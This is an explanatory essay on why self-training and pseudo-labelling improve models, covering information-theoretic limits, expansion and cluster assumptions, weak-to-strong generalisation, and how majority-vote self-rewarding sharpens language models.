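# Why models improve when trained on their own unlabelled judgments, and whether the gains extend to values

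## What self-training is and why its gains need explaining

Self-training is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model labels data and then learns from its own labels. A label is the answer that goes with an input, such as "spam" for an email or "true" for a claim about geography. People usually supply the labels, which is slow and expensive, whereas self-training uses unlabelled inputs, which are close to free. Researchers now apply it widely to language models, and accuracy often rises by a wide margin even though nobody told the model which of its labels were right.

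*Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard loop. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, first trains on a small set of human-labelled examples. It then predicts a class for each unlabelled input. The algorithm keeps only the predictions whose confidence passes a threshold and treats these "pseudo-labels" as correct, even when they are wrong. A new classifier trains on both the human labels and the pseudo-labels, and the cycle repeats until no unlabelled inputs remain or no prediction passes the threshold.

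Without the selection step, Amini and colleagues note, the classifier would label everything at once and the retrained classifier would perform exactly like the first one, since it would be learning to give the answers it already gives. A model's predictions therefore have to be filtered, corrected or otherwise changed before they become its training targets. A wrong pseudo-label can still get through the filter and make similar mistakes more likely in the next round.

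### Word senses and handwritten digits

*Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) used the loop to tell apart the senses of ambiguous English words. One example was "plant", which occurred 7,538 times in the text collection. Yarowsky picked two seed words, "life" for the living kind and "manufacturing" for the factory kind. Occurrences near a seed word became the first labelled examples, 82 of the living kind and 106 of the factory kind, which left 98% unlabelled. A classifier trained on these examples learned further clues, such as "animal" for the living kind and "equipment" for the factory kind. The new clues let it label sentences that contained neither seed word, and those sentences supplied more clues.

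The loop also removed an example from the training set if the classifier was no longer confident about its label. Yarowsky had found, in 37,232 hand-tagged examples, that a word occurring more than once in a document keeps the same sense there 99.8% of the time. The algorithm could therefore overrule a label that differed from the word's other labels in the same document. With dictionary definitions as seeds, average accuracy over twelve words was 94.8% without this document rule and 96.5% with it. A classifier trained on hand-made labels, without the rule, got 96.1%. Self-training's small lead therefore came from a fact about documents that a person had built into the algorithm.

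The term "pseudo-label" in its present sense comes from work on neural networks. In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) trained a network on unlabelled images by treating the class it currently rated most probable as the true label, and recomputed these labels at every update. Their weight in training started at zero and grew, so that early, poor guesses did little damage. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a network with 100 labelled images misclassified 21.89% of the test digits. Adding pseudo-labels for the unlabelled images cut the error to 16.15%. It fell to 10.49% when the network was also first trained to reconstruct corrupted images, which requires no labels.

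### Language models and their vocabulary

Yarowsky's classifier had no information about plants before it was given the seeds, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal before the self-training loop begins. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Pretraining uses an enormous body of text to adjust the weights so that the network gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a pretrained model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained as an assistant. Post-training is any change developers make to the weights after that, for instance to make the model follow instructions.

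Fine-tuning trains a model on examples that pair an input with a target output, adjusting the weights to make the target more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own outputs instead of copying a target, some procedure gives each output a score (the reward), and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Prompting does not change the weights. A zero-shot prompt contains the question without any examples, while a few-shot prompt puts labelled examples before the question, from which the model often picks up both the task and the form of the answer.

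The simplest way to self-train a language model is to fine-tune it on its own answers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) analyses one version, in which the model generates many responses to each prompt, scores them by a measure of its own certainty, and trains on the top scorer. Agreement among a model's answers can also serve as a reward. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model answered each mathematics problem 64 times, and the most common final answer became the pseudo-label. Each response received a reward of 1 if it matched that label and 0 if it did not. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest for school students, a model with seven billion weights went from 12.9% to 40.2% correct without access to the answer key. A model can also grade its own whole responses, which extends self-training to tasks with no short final answer to vote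 on.

"Self-improvement" is a broader term than "self-training". *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the improvement loop run without continuing human supervision, so separate teacher models and automatic checkers can take part. If the loop includes a program that checks proofs, it is easy to see why the model gets better at proofs. The gains need explaining when every label comes from the model itself.

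### The information puzzle

A label the model produces is computed from the input and the model's weights, plus a random draw if the model samples its answers. The draw is unrelated to the right answer. So someone who already had the input and the weights, and unlimited time to compute with them, would learn nothing more about the right answer from the label.

Information theory makes this exact. The mutual information I(T; Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about T. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that if Z comes from Y by any computation, with or without independent randomness, then I(T; Z) ≤ I(T; Y). Let T be the true labels, W the weights before self-training, U the unlabelled inputs and W′ the weights afterwards. Since W′ comes from W and U alone,

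I(T; W′) ≤ I(T; W, U).

More rounds do not help, because the weights after any number of rounds still depend only on W, U and chance. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a stricter limit for loops in which the model also writes its own questions. Without U, the new weights can contain no more information about the target than the old ones did. The proof assumes that neither the generating nor the training uses any signal about the target from outside the weights, such as fresh data or a check against true answers.

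Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a model that learns to reproduce its predecessor's outputs perfectly is the same model again. Filtering or sampling noise can change the model, but nothing in the procedure makes the change an improvement.

Self-training can still raise accuracy, because a model can become more accurate without gaining information. Suppose a model faces 100 yes-or-no questions. On 80 of them it gives the right answer with probability 0.6, and on the other 20 with probability 0.4. A single sampled answer is then right 56% of the time on average (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). If the model is then trained to always give whichever answer it favours, a change that researchers call sharpening, its accuracy rises to 80%, even though the training added no facts about the world.

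The drawback is that the model now gets the remaining 20 questions wrong every time, and taking more votes would not have prevented this. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish wrong majorities that arise by chance in a small sample, which more samples would correct, from those that would persist however many samples were drawn. They conclude that the second kind is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

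### Where a gain can come from

The unlabelled inputs are one legitimate source, since U is on the right-hand side of the inequality. Yarowsky's unlabelled text, for example, already showed that "animal" and "life" appear near the same uses of "plant". Such patterns help only if the way the inputs group is related to the labels one wants, a condition theorists call compatibility. Expansion is a more precise condition of this kind, requiring roughly that examples of a class have many neighbours in the same class.

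For language models, the pretrained weights are probably the larger source. What they contain is usually called *hidden knowledge*, and Huang and colleagues treat self-improvement as a way of making it easier to reach. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that strong reasoning is already latent in pretrained weights and that remarkably few examples bring it out. The dependence on prior knowledge also shows in the failures. The model that gained 27 points on AIME was a mathematics specialist, and when Zuo and colleagues trained it the same way on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), whose method also has the model write its own problems, concedes that the method "can only amplify existing knowledge" and that errors the model makes consistently still get into the training data.

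Other facts describe the labels as a whole and can hold even if no one knows any individual label. They include label balance (the share of examples in each class), Yarowsky's document rule, which limits the labels that may occur together, and the required form of an answer. Zuo and colleagues broke down one small model's results on a mathematics benchmark by difficulty. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. A model that only lacked mathematical ability should do better on the easiest problems. Its responses to those problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a cap of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on the same problems rose to 71.2%. Some of that gain probably came from learning to finish and state an answer.

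The last source is computation. Shannon's theory, from which the inequality comes, ignores how hard information is to extract. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that computation can create usable information for a learner with limited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules fit on a page, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play from them. No real player can, so what the network learned was, for practical purposes, new information.

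The AlphaZero example makes self-training look somewhat better than it is. The rules of a game also determine who won, so AlphaZero learned from outcomes that were certainly correct, whereas a model grading its own answers has no such check. The general point still applies, because drawing 64 answers and counting how often each one occurs takes more computation than producing a single answer, and training can store the result in the weights. Zenil and colleagues accept that more computation gives better access to the available information, but insist that it does not raise the ceiling.

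Researchers can also introduce outside information through their choices, and even a small choice can have a large effect. When Yarowsky's loop started from two seed words for "sake" (the benefit or the drink), it labelled 59.6% of the examples correctly, while always guessing the more common sense would have scored 82.8%. Seeds from a dictionary definition raised the loop's score to 95.8%. Lee trained on 100 labelled digits but used another 1,000 labelled digits to choose the settings. *On-Policy Self-Training* uses hand-picked topics and lists a stopping rule that needs no labels as an open problem.

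The choice of when to stop training deserves particular suspicion, because it can depend on true answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that training on self-generated rewards typically helps at first and then does harm. Anyone who reports the peak performance must have used true answers to find it. Choosing a prompt, or a task on which the model's votes happen to be good, raises the same worry, and papers seldom record how many alternatives the researchers tried.

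### What counts as new competence

A report that a model "improved itself" may mean only that it became more accurate on the inputs it trained on. In the AIME result, for example, the same contest questions served as training data and as the test. This is legitimate as long as the answers stay hidden, and improvement on those inputs is enough if the goal is to label a particular dataset.

Higher accuracy on unseen inputs is a stronger claim. Zuo and colleagues trained on one benchmark at a time and found gains on the others. He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one problem per run, with its own confidence as the reward. In 22 runs, the model grew more confident, but whether its top answer was right or wrong did not change. Two runs turned a wrong answer right, and one turned a right answer wrong. They then trained on six problems where the answers earning the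 highest reward were mostly wrong, and tested two problems outside the training set. Both went from wrong to right. These were the same two problems that direct training had corrected, so the model's most confident samples on them were already mostly correct. Training on unrelated problems strengthened its existing preference for those answers.

In the strictest sense, a model has improved only if it now produces correct answers it could hardly produce before. Testing this requires many samples from the original model, usually scored by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that goes from solving a problem once in fifty tries to solving it every time has become much more reliable, but it could already produce the solution. Zuo and colleagues' trained model beat the original model's majority vote by more than 20 points in one run. This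 does not show improvement in the strict sense either, because the original model's samples can include the correct answer even when most of them agree on a wrong one.

Evidence for this last kind of competence is scarce even where the rewards are correct. In a 2025 study cited by Wang and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning against true answers mainly strengthens lines of reasoning the pretrained model could already sample. A model's own labels are less accurate, so it would be surprising if training on them produced more of this competence.

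## Theory: what structure in the unlabelled inputs can add

Patterns in unlabelled inputs help only if they are compatible with the desired labels. Theorists have formalised this condition in several ways, and each explains how unlabelled inputs can correct wrong pseudo-labels.

### Three assumptions

The smoothness assumption holds that similar inputs usually share a label. If fifty-one emails differ only in the recipient's name, either all of them are spam or none is. Suppose a classifier gives fifty of them the right pseudo-label and one the wrong one. A new classifier that has to give near-copies the same label cannot match all fifty-one pseudo-labels. It matches the most by agreeing with the fifty, which corrects the error in the remaining one.

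The cluster assumption is that inputs form dense groups whose members mostly share a label. If so, correct labels can spread through a group, even between emails that may look quite different, because a chain of small changes connects them. For example, if 80% of the pseudo-labels in a group are "spam", training can change the rest to "spam" too. Photographs of dogs and boats probably form such groups, but it is much less clear that moral categories do.

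Low-density separation is the assumption that the boundary between classes runs through a region with few inputs. If a classifier's boundary cuts through a dense group, the pseudo-labels on one side are wrong, and moving the boundary to a sparser region corrects them. Lee's method tends to move the boundary this way, because as a network grows more confident about its own labels, its boundary moves away from the inputs.

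All three assumptions depend on how the learner measures similarity. "The food was good" and "the food was not good" share almost all their words but should get opposite labels. A learner that measured similarity by counting shared words would wrongly spread the label of one to the other.

### Scattered and clumped errors

How well neighbours correct errors depends on where the errors are. Suppose a classifier has labelled 900 of the 1,000 inputs in a class correctly and 100 wrongly. Each input has 20 neighbours, all from the same class, and its new label is the one most of them have.

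If the 100 errors fall at random, an input has two wrong neighbours on average. The vote goes wrong only if at least 11 of the 20 neighbours are wrong, which happens about seven times in ten million, so a single round of voting removes nearly every error.

If the same 100 errors form one clump, the pseudo-labels are still 90% accurate, but an input in the middle of the clump has 20 wrongly labelled neighbours and keeps its wrong label by 20 votes to none. Only inputs near the edge have both correctly and wrongly labelled neighbours, in almost equal numbers, so the edge moves slowly if at all.

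Real classifiers tend to make mistakes on clusters of similar inputs. A model computes its label from the input, so it gets certain inputs wrong every time, and it is likely to get similar inputs wrong for the same reason. For this reason, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object to theories that treat a model's mistakes as random noise added to the true labels.

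### Expansion

A clump can still be corrected if it has enough neighbours outside it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem about neural networks based on this idea in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*.

For each input x, the set B(x) contains everything within a small distance of x or of an altered copy of x, such as a cropped version of a photograph. Two inputs x and x' are neighbours if B(x) and B(x') overlap. The neighbourhood N(V) of a set of inputs V contains all the neighbours of its members.

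Expansion requires small sets to have large neighbourhoods. Let P(V) be the share of a class that lies in V. The class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every V with P(V) ≤ a also satisfies

P(N(V)) ≥ min{c · P(V), 1}.

If c = 5, for example, the neighbourhood of any subset containing a tenth of the class must cover at least half of the class. The condition applies to every small subset, including the most compact ones.

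The clump of 100 errors would fail this test if the inputs were spread evenly over a flat sheet. With the 20 nearest inputs as neighbours, a round clump and its rim would hold about 210 inputs, an expansion factor of only 2.1. But images and texts vary in far more than two dimensions, where the rim can be much larger. Widening a disc by 10% multiplies its area by 1.21, while widening a 100-dimensional ball by 10% multiplies its volume by nearly 14,000. For a class shaped like a bell curve in many dimensions, Wei and colleagues show that sets of up to 16% of the class can expand sixfold, even with neighbourhoods that are small compared with the distances between typical inputs.

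The classes also have to be separate. Let μ be the share of inputs x whose neighbourhood B(x) reaches into another class. Larger neighbourhoods increase expansion but usually increase μ too.

The theorem's last requirement is consistency. The new classifier, or student, learns to match the pseudo-labels, and training also penalises it whenever its answer changes within B(x). Self-training does not include this penalty by default, and the theorem does not cover versions without it.

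To see why the combination works, suppose that c = 5 and that the pseudo-labels are wrong for 10% of a class. A perfectly consistent student that keeps all these errors must give the same wrong labels to their neighbours, which make up at least 50% of the class. Since only 10% of the class has wrong pseudo-labels, the student contradicts correct ones on at least 40% of it. A student that labels the whole class correctly contradicts only 10% of the pseudo-labels. A student that matches the pseudo-labels as closely as consistency allows will therefore abandon the wrong ones.

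The general result is a bound on the student's error:

student's error ≤ (2/(c − 1)) × pseudo-label error + (2c/(c − 1)) × μ.

The result requires the pseudo-labels to be wrong for less than a third of the examples in each class, and every set up to the size of the worst class's errors to expand by a factor greater than 3. The c in the formula is the smaller of that factor and 1/ā, where ā is the share of wrong pseudo-labels in the worst class.

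If the classes are perfectly separate (μ = 0), the bound implies improvement for any c above 3. At c = 3 the multiplier is 1, so the student might be no better than its labels. The following values apply when 10% of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong, which caps c at 10.

| Expansion factor c | Guaranteed error if μ = 0 | Guaranteed error if μ = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 6.3% |
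| 10 | 2.2% | 3.3% |

The guaranteed improvement shrinks quickly when separation is imperfect, and at c = 5 it disappears once μ reaches 2%. Poor starting labels also limit it. If 30% of the labels in each class are wrong, c cannot exceed 3.33, and the best possible guarantee is an error of at most 25.7%.

Wei and colleagues also prove a result that uses no pseudo-labels. A classifier that is as consistent as possible, and that uses every class often enough, recovers the true classes, though not their names, with an error of at most 2μ or cμ/(c − 1), whichever is larger. Here c need only exceed 1, but it must do so for every set of up to half a class. Structure in the inputs can show where one class ends and another begins, but not what each is called, so the classifier might call every dog a boat and every boat a dog. In ordinary self-training, the pseudo-labels supply the names, as long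 as most of them are right.

### Does expansion hold for real images?

Expansion is a property of all the inputs that could occur. A training set does not have it, because any two of its photographs are usually too far apart to be neighbours. The theory therefore depends on the network's consistency extending from the training photographs to the possible images between them.

Wei and colleagues therefore tested the idea on an image generator, which can produce the images in between on demand. They trained a classifier on 1,000 generated images for each of ten categories, such as dog, car and fungus, and it reached 93.74% accuracy. For each image in a sample, they then searched the generator's output for a very similar image that the classifier got wrong. They found one for 20% of the sample, at a distance equivalent to changing each pixel by 2.4% of its range. The misclassified images made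 up 6.26% of the total, so their neighbourhood was about three times the size of the misclassified set.

The team next trained a new classifier on the old one's labels for 10,000 further images per category, with a consistency penalty. Accuracy rose to 95.69%, with nearly a third fewer errors. The new classifier correctly labelled 67.27% of the misclassified images from the search, and did best on those closest to a correctly classified image. This is good evidence that the corrections came from the influence of neighbours, but weaker evidence for the theorem's premise, because the premise requires every small set to expand and the experiment measured the errors as a whole.

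Another of their experiments separates the effect of pseudo-labels from that of consistency. A network trained on MNIST, the handwritten digits that Lee used, got 57.3% right on MNIST-M, a version with coloured photographic backgrounds. Training on its own pseudo-labels for the new images raised this to 60.7%, and adding a consistency penalty raised it to 79.8%. On another pair of datasets, both of everyday objects, pseudo-labels added 3.3 points and the penalty only 0.3 more.

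Removing the pseudo-labels did much more harm. A network trained to be confident and consistent on MNIST-M, with true labels only for the original digits, scored 28.9%, far below the network that had never seen the new images. It had presumably sorted the images into groups that did not match the digits. Each reported figure is the highest accuracy on labelled test images at any point during training, so the figures probably overstate every method's accuracy somewhat.

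### Linear classifiers: when self-training changes nothing

Simpler classifiers permit exact calculations, and these show that self-training can leave every label as it was. Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, studied inputs of the form

x = yXμ + σg.

Here y is the true label, +1 or −1, and μ is now a fixed direction that distinguishes the two classes. The positive number X measures how strongly an input shows its class, g is random noise in all directions, and σ is the noise level. A linear classifier also has a direction, and it labels each input by the sign of the input's component along that direction. The ideal classifier points along μ. Self-training starts from an imperfect classifier, uses it to label an unlimited number of inputs, and fits a new classifier to those labels by least squares.

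In their negative result, X is the absolute value of a normally distributed variable, so many inputs show their class only faintly and there is no gap, or margin, between the classes. The new classifier then points in the same direction as the old one and labels every input as the old one did. Keeping only the confident pseudo-labels does not help, whatever the threshold, because yX follows a normal distribution centred on zero. The unlabelled inputs therefore form a single elongated cloud, with no sparse region between the classes.

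In the positive result, X never falls below some margin γ. If the first classifier is good enough relative to the noise, the new one can align much more closely with μ. The cotangent of the angle between the new classifier and μ, which grows as the angle shrinks, increases exponentially with α²γ²/σ², where α measures how well the first classifier lined up with μ. Because α and γ are multiplied, a larger margin helps more when the first classifier is better aligned.

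Self-training can improve a classifier even without a margin if the training is regularised, meaning that a penalty or restriction favours simpler solutions (such as a preference for labels with a short description). The negative result applies to least squares without regularisation. Oymak and Gulcu show that, even with no margin, stopping after a single training step multiplies the cotangent of the angle between the classifier and the ideal direction by 1 + 1/σ². With σ = 1, a classifier that starts 45 degrees from the ideal direction ends up about 27 degrees from it. A penalty on large weights also helps. Both methods pull the classifier towards the direction in which the inputs vary most, which in this model happens to be the direction that separates the classes.

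Regularisation also prevents a more general failure, in which a model becomes more confident without changing any of its answers. With the losses commonly used for classification, a model can reduce its loss on its own pseudo-labels this way by scaling up all its scores. This is the pattern He and colleagues saw in most of their runs on a single mathematics problem, though they used a different method.

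Oymak and Gulcu also give an example where self-training follows the wrong margin. The true classes lie to the left and right with a gap between them, but the gap between the upper and lower inputs is wider. A learner looking for the widest gap without labels will separate top from bottom. It will form clean groups with high confidence but learn nothing about the true classes.

### Students that exceed their teachers

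In practice the labels often come from a separate, weaker teacher, such as a simple rule or a smaller language model. When the student trained on those labels ends up more accurate than the teacher, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. Lang and colleagues divide it into two effects. In pseudo-label correction, the student gets inputs right that the teacher labelled wrongly. In coverage expansion, it does well on inputs that the teacher did not label at all, much as Yarowsky's classifier learned to handle sentences without a seed word.

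Their main example uses film reviews. The teacher is a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student whose only input is word counts can copy this rule perfectly by ignoring every other word. It then repeats all the rule's mistakes and has no basis for judging the reviews the rule left unlabelled. To improve on the teacher, the student has to be unable, or at least unlikely, to reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

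An older theorem by Blum and Mitchell, which Lang and colleagues recover as a special case, covers the ideal case. The teacher and student use separate features of the input, such as the links to a web page and the words on it, and these features are statistically independent within each true class. The teacher's mistakes within a class are then unrelated to the features the student uses. If the teacher is wrong on a share α of a class and the student disagrees with the teacher on a share d, the student's error is at most (d − α)/(1 − 2α). For example, a student that disagrees 26% of the time with a teacher that is wrong 20% of the time is wrong at most 10% of the time, half the teacher's error rate.

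The newer theory replaces independence with expansion between groups of inputs. For pseudo-label correction, it asks whether the correctly labelled inputs that the student gets right have enough neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. Here c compares shares of the two groups, so values below 1 can be useful. If c = 0.8, half of the correctly labelled group must have neighbours making up at least 40% of the wrongly labelled group. For a perfectly consistent student that fits the teacher's labels well enough, the bound is

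student's error ≤ disagreement with teacher + α(1 − 3c/2).

Without expansion, the student's error is only guaranteed to be at most the disagreement plus α. Expansion shrinks the second term of this bound and makes it negative once c exceeds two thirds.

Lang and colleagues also relax the consistency requirement. Wei and colleagues' theorem counts an input as inconsistent if even one of its neighbours gets a different answer. Lang and colleagues require only that most inputs agree with most of their neighbours, provided that expansion does not depend on a few unusual connections. This weaker requirement fits ordinary training better, since students often surpass their teachers without a special consistency penalty.

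To test the theory, the team trained a linear classifier on embeddings of the reviews. An embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The team defined a review's neighbours as its possible paraphrases and estimated expansion using paraphrases written by language models.

The student was more accurate than the rule on negative reviews but not on positive ones. The rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, and the student mislabelled only 4% of them. Measured expansion was 0.85, and a sharper version of the bound gave an error of at most 5%. Among positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. Expansion was 0.50 and the bound was 37%, so the theory did not guarantee an improvement. Wei and colleagues' condition, adapted to these data, held for the negative reviews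 and failed for the positive ones. On reviews containing neither word, or equal numbers of both, the student was wrong 16% of the time for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. All the student error rates are the worst of five training runs.

These results come from one dataset and one very crude teacher, and the expansion figures are estimates. Finding the set that expands least is computationally intractable, so the researchers examined only sets produced by classifiers they had trained. They also needed the true labels to know which pseudo-labels were wrong, so someone without those labels could not have used the same measurements to predict which class would improve.

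The result also applies only partly to a model that trains on its own labels. The film-review student improved because it could not easily fit the rule's mistakes, whereas a language model can easily fit mistakes it has just made. The "structure in the inputs" also came largely from pretrained networks, which supplied both the student's measure of similarity and the paraphrases. For language models, the structure of the inputs is hard to separate from the knowledge in the weights.

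### How little unlabelled inputs may help

All these gains rest on assumptions about the labels. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) asked what gains remain without those assumptions. They gave the learner perfect knowledge of the input distribution, which is more than any real collection of unlabelled inputs could provide, and worked out how many labelled examples it still needed.

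Their simplest case is a threshold on a line, where inputs below an unknown cut-off have one label and inputs above it have the other. To be 95% sure of an error below 1%, a learner needs at most 300 labelled examples if it doesn't know the distribution of the inputs, and at most 185 if it knows the distribution exactly. When the demands on accuracy and certainty are strict, even perfect knowledge of the distribution can't do much better than halve the number of labelled examples needed.

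The proof uses the fact that stretching the line in some places and squeezing it in others can turn any smooth distribution of inputs into an even one, while a threshold on the original line is still a threshold on the new one. The peaks and valleys in the original distribution therefore contain no information about where the cut-off lies, unless one assumes that it is more likely to lie in a valley. Knowing the distribution helps only a little, by letting the learner place its guess so that equal shares of the inputs lie between it and the nearest labelled example on either side.

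Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that the saving in labels is limited to a constant factor for any given family of possible rules. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) partly confirms this. For a finite family, the saving is at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of rules, if the learner without unlabelled inputs may make twice as many errors. But no single limit applies to all families. In the paper's example, the label copies one of n yes-or-no features. For certain distributions of the inputs, the number of labels needed grows with n for a learner without unlabelled data, but not for a learner with it. In general, unlabelled inputs can show which rules nearly always agree, so the learner doesn't need labels to choose between them.

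Singh, Nowak and Zhu found the pessimism overdone for different reasons. Their paper, *Unlabeled data: Now it helps, now it doesn't*, identified large classes of problems where unlabelled data significantly reduces the error for a given number of labels. A decade later, *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues, 2019) still described the conditions for such gains as not fully understood.

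The worst-case results do not contradict the expansion theorems, because those theorems assume that the labels follow the structure of the inputs. Even under a strict form of the cluster assumption, Ben-David and colleagues limit how much unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels needed, but the limit is roughly the number of input dimensions. The images in the generator experiment had 128 by 128 pixels and three colour channels, or 49,152 dimensions, so the limit still allows a very large benefit.

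Their more troubling examples are cases where the assumptions look satisfied but still mislead. Suppose each class forms a bell curve, one narrow and one wide, and the curves overlap. The inputs form two visible clusters, each dominated by one class, as the cluster assumption requires. Yet a classifier that puts its boundary at the sparsest point between the clusters is wrong about 21% of the time, compared with 17% for the best threshold. In a more extreme example, cutting at the sparsest point doubles the error. A learner that used only labelled examples would eventually find the best threshold, but one that always cut at the sparsest point would keep making the extra errors no matter how many unlabelled inputs it had.

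## Theory: what a pretrained model's existing beliefs can add

A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question, and theorists treat these probabilities as the model's beliefs. These beliefs can improve the model's labels in two ways. Training can concentrate probability on the answer the model already favours, or the model's answers to other questions can provide evidence that the favoured answer is wrong.

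### How a vote turns into near certainty

He and colleagues worked out where training on a model's own majority vote leads, using the same reward of 1 or 0 as Zuo and colleagues. Each round of training looks for the new model that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ current model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so this term penalises large changes. The number β sets the size of the penalty.

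The problem has a known exact solution. The new model multiplies the probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Responses with the majority answer gain a factor of e^(1/β), while all others keep a factor of 1. If the majority answer had probability p, it now has

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1 the factor is e, about 2.72. An answer that starts at 0.40 moves to 1.087/(1.087 + 0.60) = 0.64 after one round and to 0.83 after two. "Majority" here means the most common answer, so 0.40 can be enough to win. The table shows this answer and a less popular one that starts at 0.20.

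| Round | Majority answer | Less popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.003 |

Actual training takes only a small step towards this solution in each round. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still converges to 1 if the same answer wins every vote and every step makes progress. The theorem as stated assumes only that the probability keeps rising, which is too weak, since a probability can rise forever and still level off at 0.7. The proof uses the stronger condition that each step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the exact solution.

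The speed depends on what fraction of the way each step goes. If every step goes the whole way and the factor is e, each round eventually removes 63% of the probability left on other answers. If each step goes only a tenth of the way, that falls to about 6%.

The assumption about votes is reasonable when there are many of them, but chance matters more when there are few. If the favourite has probability 0.6 and a single rival has the rest, the rival wins a vote of nine about 27% of the time, and training then pushes the model toward the rival. In He and colleagues' own check, on four problems with 1,024 votes per round, the most common answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps.

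In the limit, responses that reach the winning answer keep their old proportions relative to each other, so the share of them that use faulty reasoning does not fall.

### What happens over many questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, its most probable answer is right and has probability 0.5. On the other 40, its most probable answer is wrong, and the right answer has probability 0.2. A single sampled answer is right 38% of the time (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2). If training continues to the limit, the model always gives the answer that was originally most probable and is right 60% of the time.

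The 22-point gain is a 30-point rise from the 60 questions minus an 8-point loss from the other 40. For each of those 40 questions, the chance that ten samples include the right answer falls from 89% before training to zero afterwards. Over all 100 questions, pass@10 falls from 96% to 60%.

Average accuracy can also rise when most of the model's favourite answers are wrong, so a rise is weaker evidence for those answers than it appears. With the same probabilities, a model whose favourite is right on only 30 of the 100 questions would improve from 29% to 30%. Wrong favourites lower accuracy only slightly, because the model already seldom answered those questions correctly.

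The original model could also have reached 60% by voting, without training, so the theorem cannot explain why Zuo and colleagues' trained model beat the original model's majority vote. The theorem treats each question separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them. Learning to finish and state an answer on one problem, for example, can change which answer gets the most votes on another.

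### When the favourite is hard to find

Voting requires answers short enough to recur. Two samples of a long proof will hardly ever match, so the model's most probable answer is much harder to identify. Huang and colleagues built their theory around this difficulty. They measure certainty by the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. A model can easily compute this probability for any given response, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model.

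Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, can miss the most probable response. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, ten second tokens are equally likely, so each response that starts with A has probability 0.06. After B, one second token has probability 0.9, so that response has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a response one-sixth as probable as the best one.

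Huang and colleagues therefore describe the gain as computational. Finding the most probable response adds no information, but training can store the result of the search. Training doesn't have to store it perfectly, because once a response has a probability above one half, so does each of its tokens, and greedy decoding will find it.

The number of samples a model needs to find its best response depends on what Huang and colleagues call coverage. If the best response has probability 1/1,000, the model needs about 1,000 samples to produce it once. The coverage coefficient is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the best response. They prove that, for the hardest families of models, any method limited to sampling responses and reading their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. Fine-tuning on the best of many samples comes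 close to that minimum. The coefficient can grow exponentially with response length, but they cite experiments in which ordinary language models produce good responses often enough to keep it manageable.

Reinforcement learning can sharpen whole responses too. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that if the reward is the log-probability of the response, the ideal result is the old distribution with every probability raised to the power α = 1 + 1/β and then rescaled. With β = 1 this squares the probabilities, and the best response in the example rises from 0.36 to 0.78. Squaring the probabilities one token at a time, as users can do by lowering a model's sampling temperature, makes the best response less likely. It raises the probability of A, a first token that does not begin the best response, from 0.60 to 0.69, because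 the adjustment does not depend on how the probability is spread over the tokens that follow.

Sharpening improves accuracy only while the more probable responses tend to be the right ones, because as α increases, accuracy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log-probability. Huang and colleagues assume such a relationship and give some evidence for it. In tests with seven models on six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 samples was often more accurate than greedy decoding.

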